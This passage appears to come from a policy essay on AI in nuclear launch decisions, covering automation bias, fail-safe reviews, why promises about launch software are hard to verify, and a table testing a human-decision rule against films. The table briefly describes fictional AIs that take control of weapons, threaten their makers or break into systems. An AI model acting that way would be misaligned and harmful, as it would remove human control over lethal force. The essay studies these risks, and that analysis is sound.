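The opposing argument is that a person may keep the power to approve a launch without really making the decision. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams argues that keeping a human in the loop is important but insufficient. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, so it could influence how leaders see a threat before anyone asks them to decide. Williams doubts that human control means much if leaders depend on AI assessments or cannot keep up with events without them. *Waltzing into uncertainty*, an academic article on AI in nuclear decisions, also argues that faster decision timelines are a source of miscalculation.

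Better software could make automation bias worse. Warning staff now deal with several harmless readings a day, which gives them practice in doubting the equipment. A program that removed the obvious errors would leave them with a few convincing ones and little practice in spotting them, which is when automation bias is most dangerous. A program that combined all the sensor data into one picture would also hide the kind of contradictions that showed the 1980 alarm was false.

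Agahi's example of the danger comes from conventional war. During the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and find targets much faster. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Agahi cites the strike as a warning against acting on assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. People still approved targets in that war, so a rule requiring human approval would have made no difference.

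Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses. The least risky use is a program that can question a warning but cannot raise one or recommend a strike. If it wrongly casts doubt on a real attack, leaders may lose the chance to launch before impact, but that loss is bearable because submarines could still retaliate. Leaders may start a war if a program wrongly confirms a false warning. A program that proposes responses offers less benefit for its risk, since nobody can check its advice against a past nuclear war, and the models Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers when asked again.

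### Fail-safe reviews

Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed country carry out fail-safe reviews, which are independent, periodic checks of whether its weapons and the systems around them are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held one between 1990 and 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and as a result the Pentagon had fitted coded devices to its submarines by 1997. Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Williams argues that future reviewers will have to drop some old assumptions, including that systems behave largely as designed and that tests can adequately validate them.

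Reviewers could also test whether a human decision has become a formality. They might run 50 exercises in which software confirms a false warning, and count how often the officers object. If nobody objected, the reviewers could be about 95 per cent confident that officers would reject fewer than 6 per cent of such warnings. The government would then know that the human decision it had promised provided little protection.

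A government can hold such a review without a rival's agreement and without showing anyone the results. The review therefore does little to reassure other countries, which cannot tell how thorough it was or whether officials acted on it.

### Why a promise about software is hard to check

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let inspectors check how many warheads a missile carried. Sethi and Samudra note that it expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two arsenals without binding limits for the first time in over fifty years. Its inspectors could not have established whether a crew or a computer would decide to launch a missile, because the missile looks the same from outside in either case.

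No government wants a rival to inspect its launch software, because the rival might find a way to block it. If the software has both a manual and an automatic setting, as Khalin says Perimeter does, an inspector who saw it set to manual could not know whether it would stay that way. Inspectors would be least welcome in a crisis, when the promise matters most. They also could not measure whether a president has enough time and information for his approval to mean something.

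Some governments also benefit from doubt about whether humans control their nuclear weapons. Medvedev's boast about the "Dead Hand" would have been less threatening if foreign inspectors had certified that three officers had to act before any launch.

Other, weaker evidence is available. A government can publish its doctrine, as the UN resolution urges, and legislators and auditors can question officials in private about whether the equipment matches it. This works better in the United States than in Russia or North Korea. Procurement records can also provide some evidence, but those in Danwatch's study of Mount Kosvinsky showed steel and cable, not who takes the last step in a launch.

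The difficulty matters less than it would for a limit on warheads. A country that secretly keeps extra warheads gains an advantage over a rival that has given them up, but secretly automating retaliation adds no deterrence, as with the Soviet doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, and the rival does not need an automatic launcher to match it. Each government can therefore keep its promise safely even if it suspects that others are cheating, though it remains exposed to the danger that another country's machine will go off by mistake.

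### Testing the rule on the films

The table uses a strict reading of the promise, because that is the reading most favourable to it. No nuclear weapon may be launched unless a person with launch authority decides to launch it after the warning arrives, and people must carry out the order.

| Film | Would the rule have prevented the disaster? | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Dr. Strangelove* | Yes, the end of the world, because there would be no doomsday machine. It would not have stopped General Ripper, who is a person abusing Plan R | A lock or a second approval to keep one general from ordering an attack |
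| *Fail Safe* | No. Nobody gave a machine the decision. A fault produced an order, and human crews obeyed it | A recall code that crews would accept |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* | Yes. The computer could still give advice, but it would have no missiles with which to make threats | Nothing, as long as the crews stayed in place |
| *WarGames* | Yes, the computer's attempt to launch and the missiles set to fire if it goes down. The false attack would still have appeared on the screens | Someone to telephone the bases, as the film's officers do |
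| *The Terminator* | Yes, if the rule were still in force when the network turned against its makers | A way to enforce it before then |
| *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* | No. The rule binds governments, and the Entity breaks in | Crews and codes that an intruder cannot bypass |
| *A House of Dynamite* | No. The president has the decision and almost no time to make it | A rehearsed option to wait until the missile lands |
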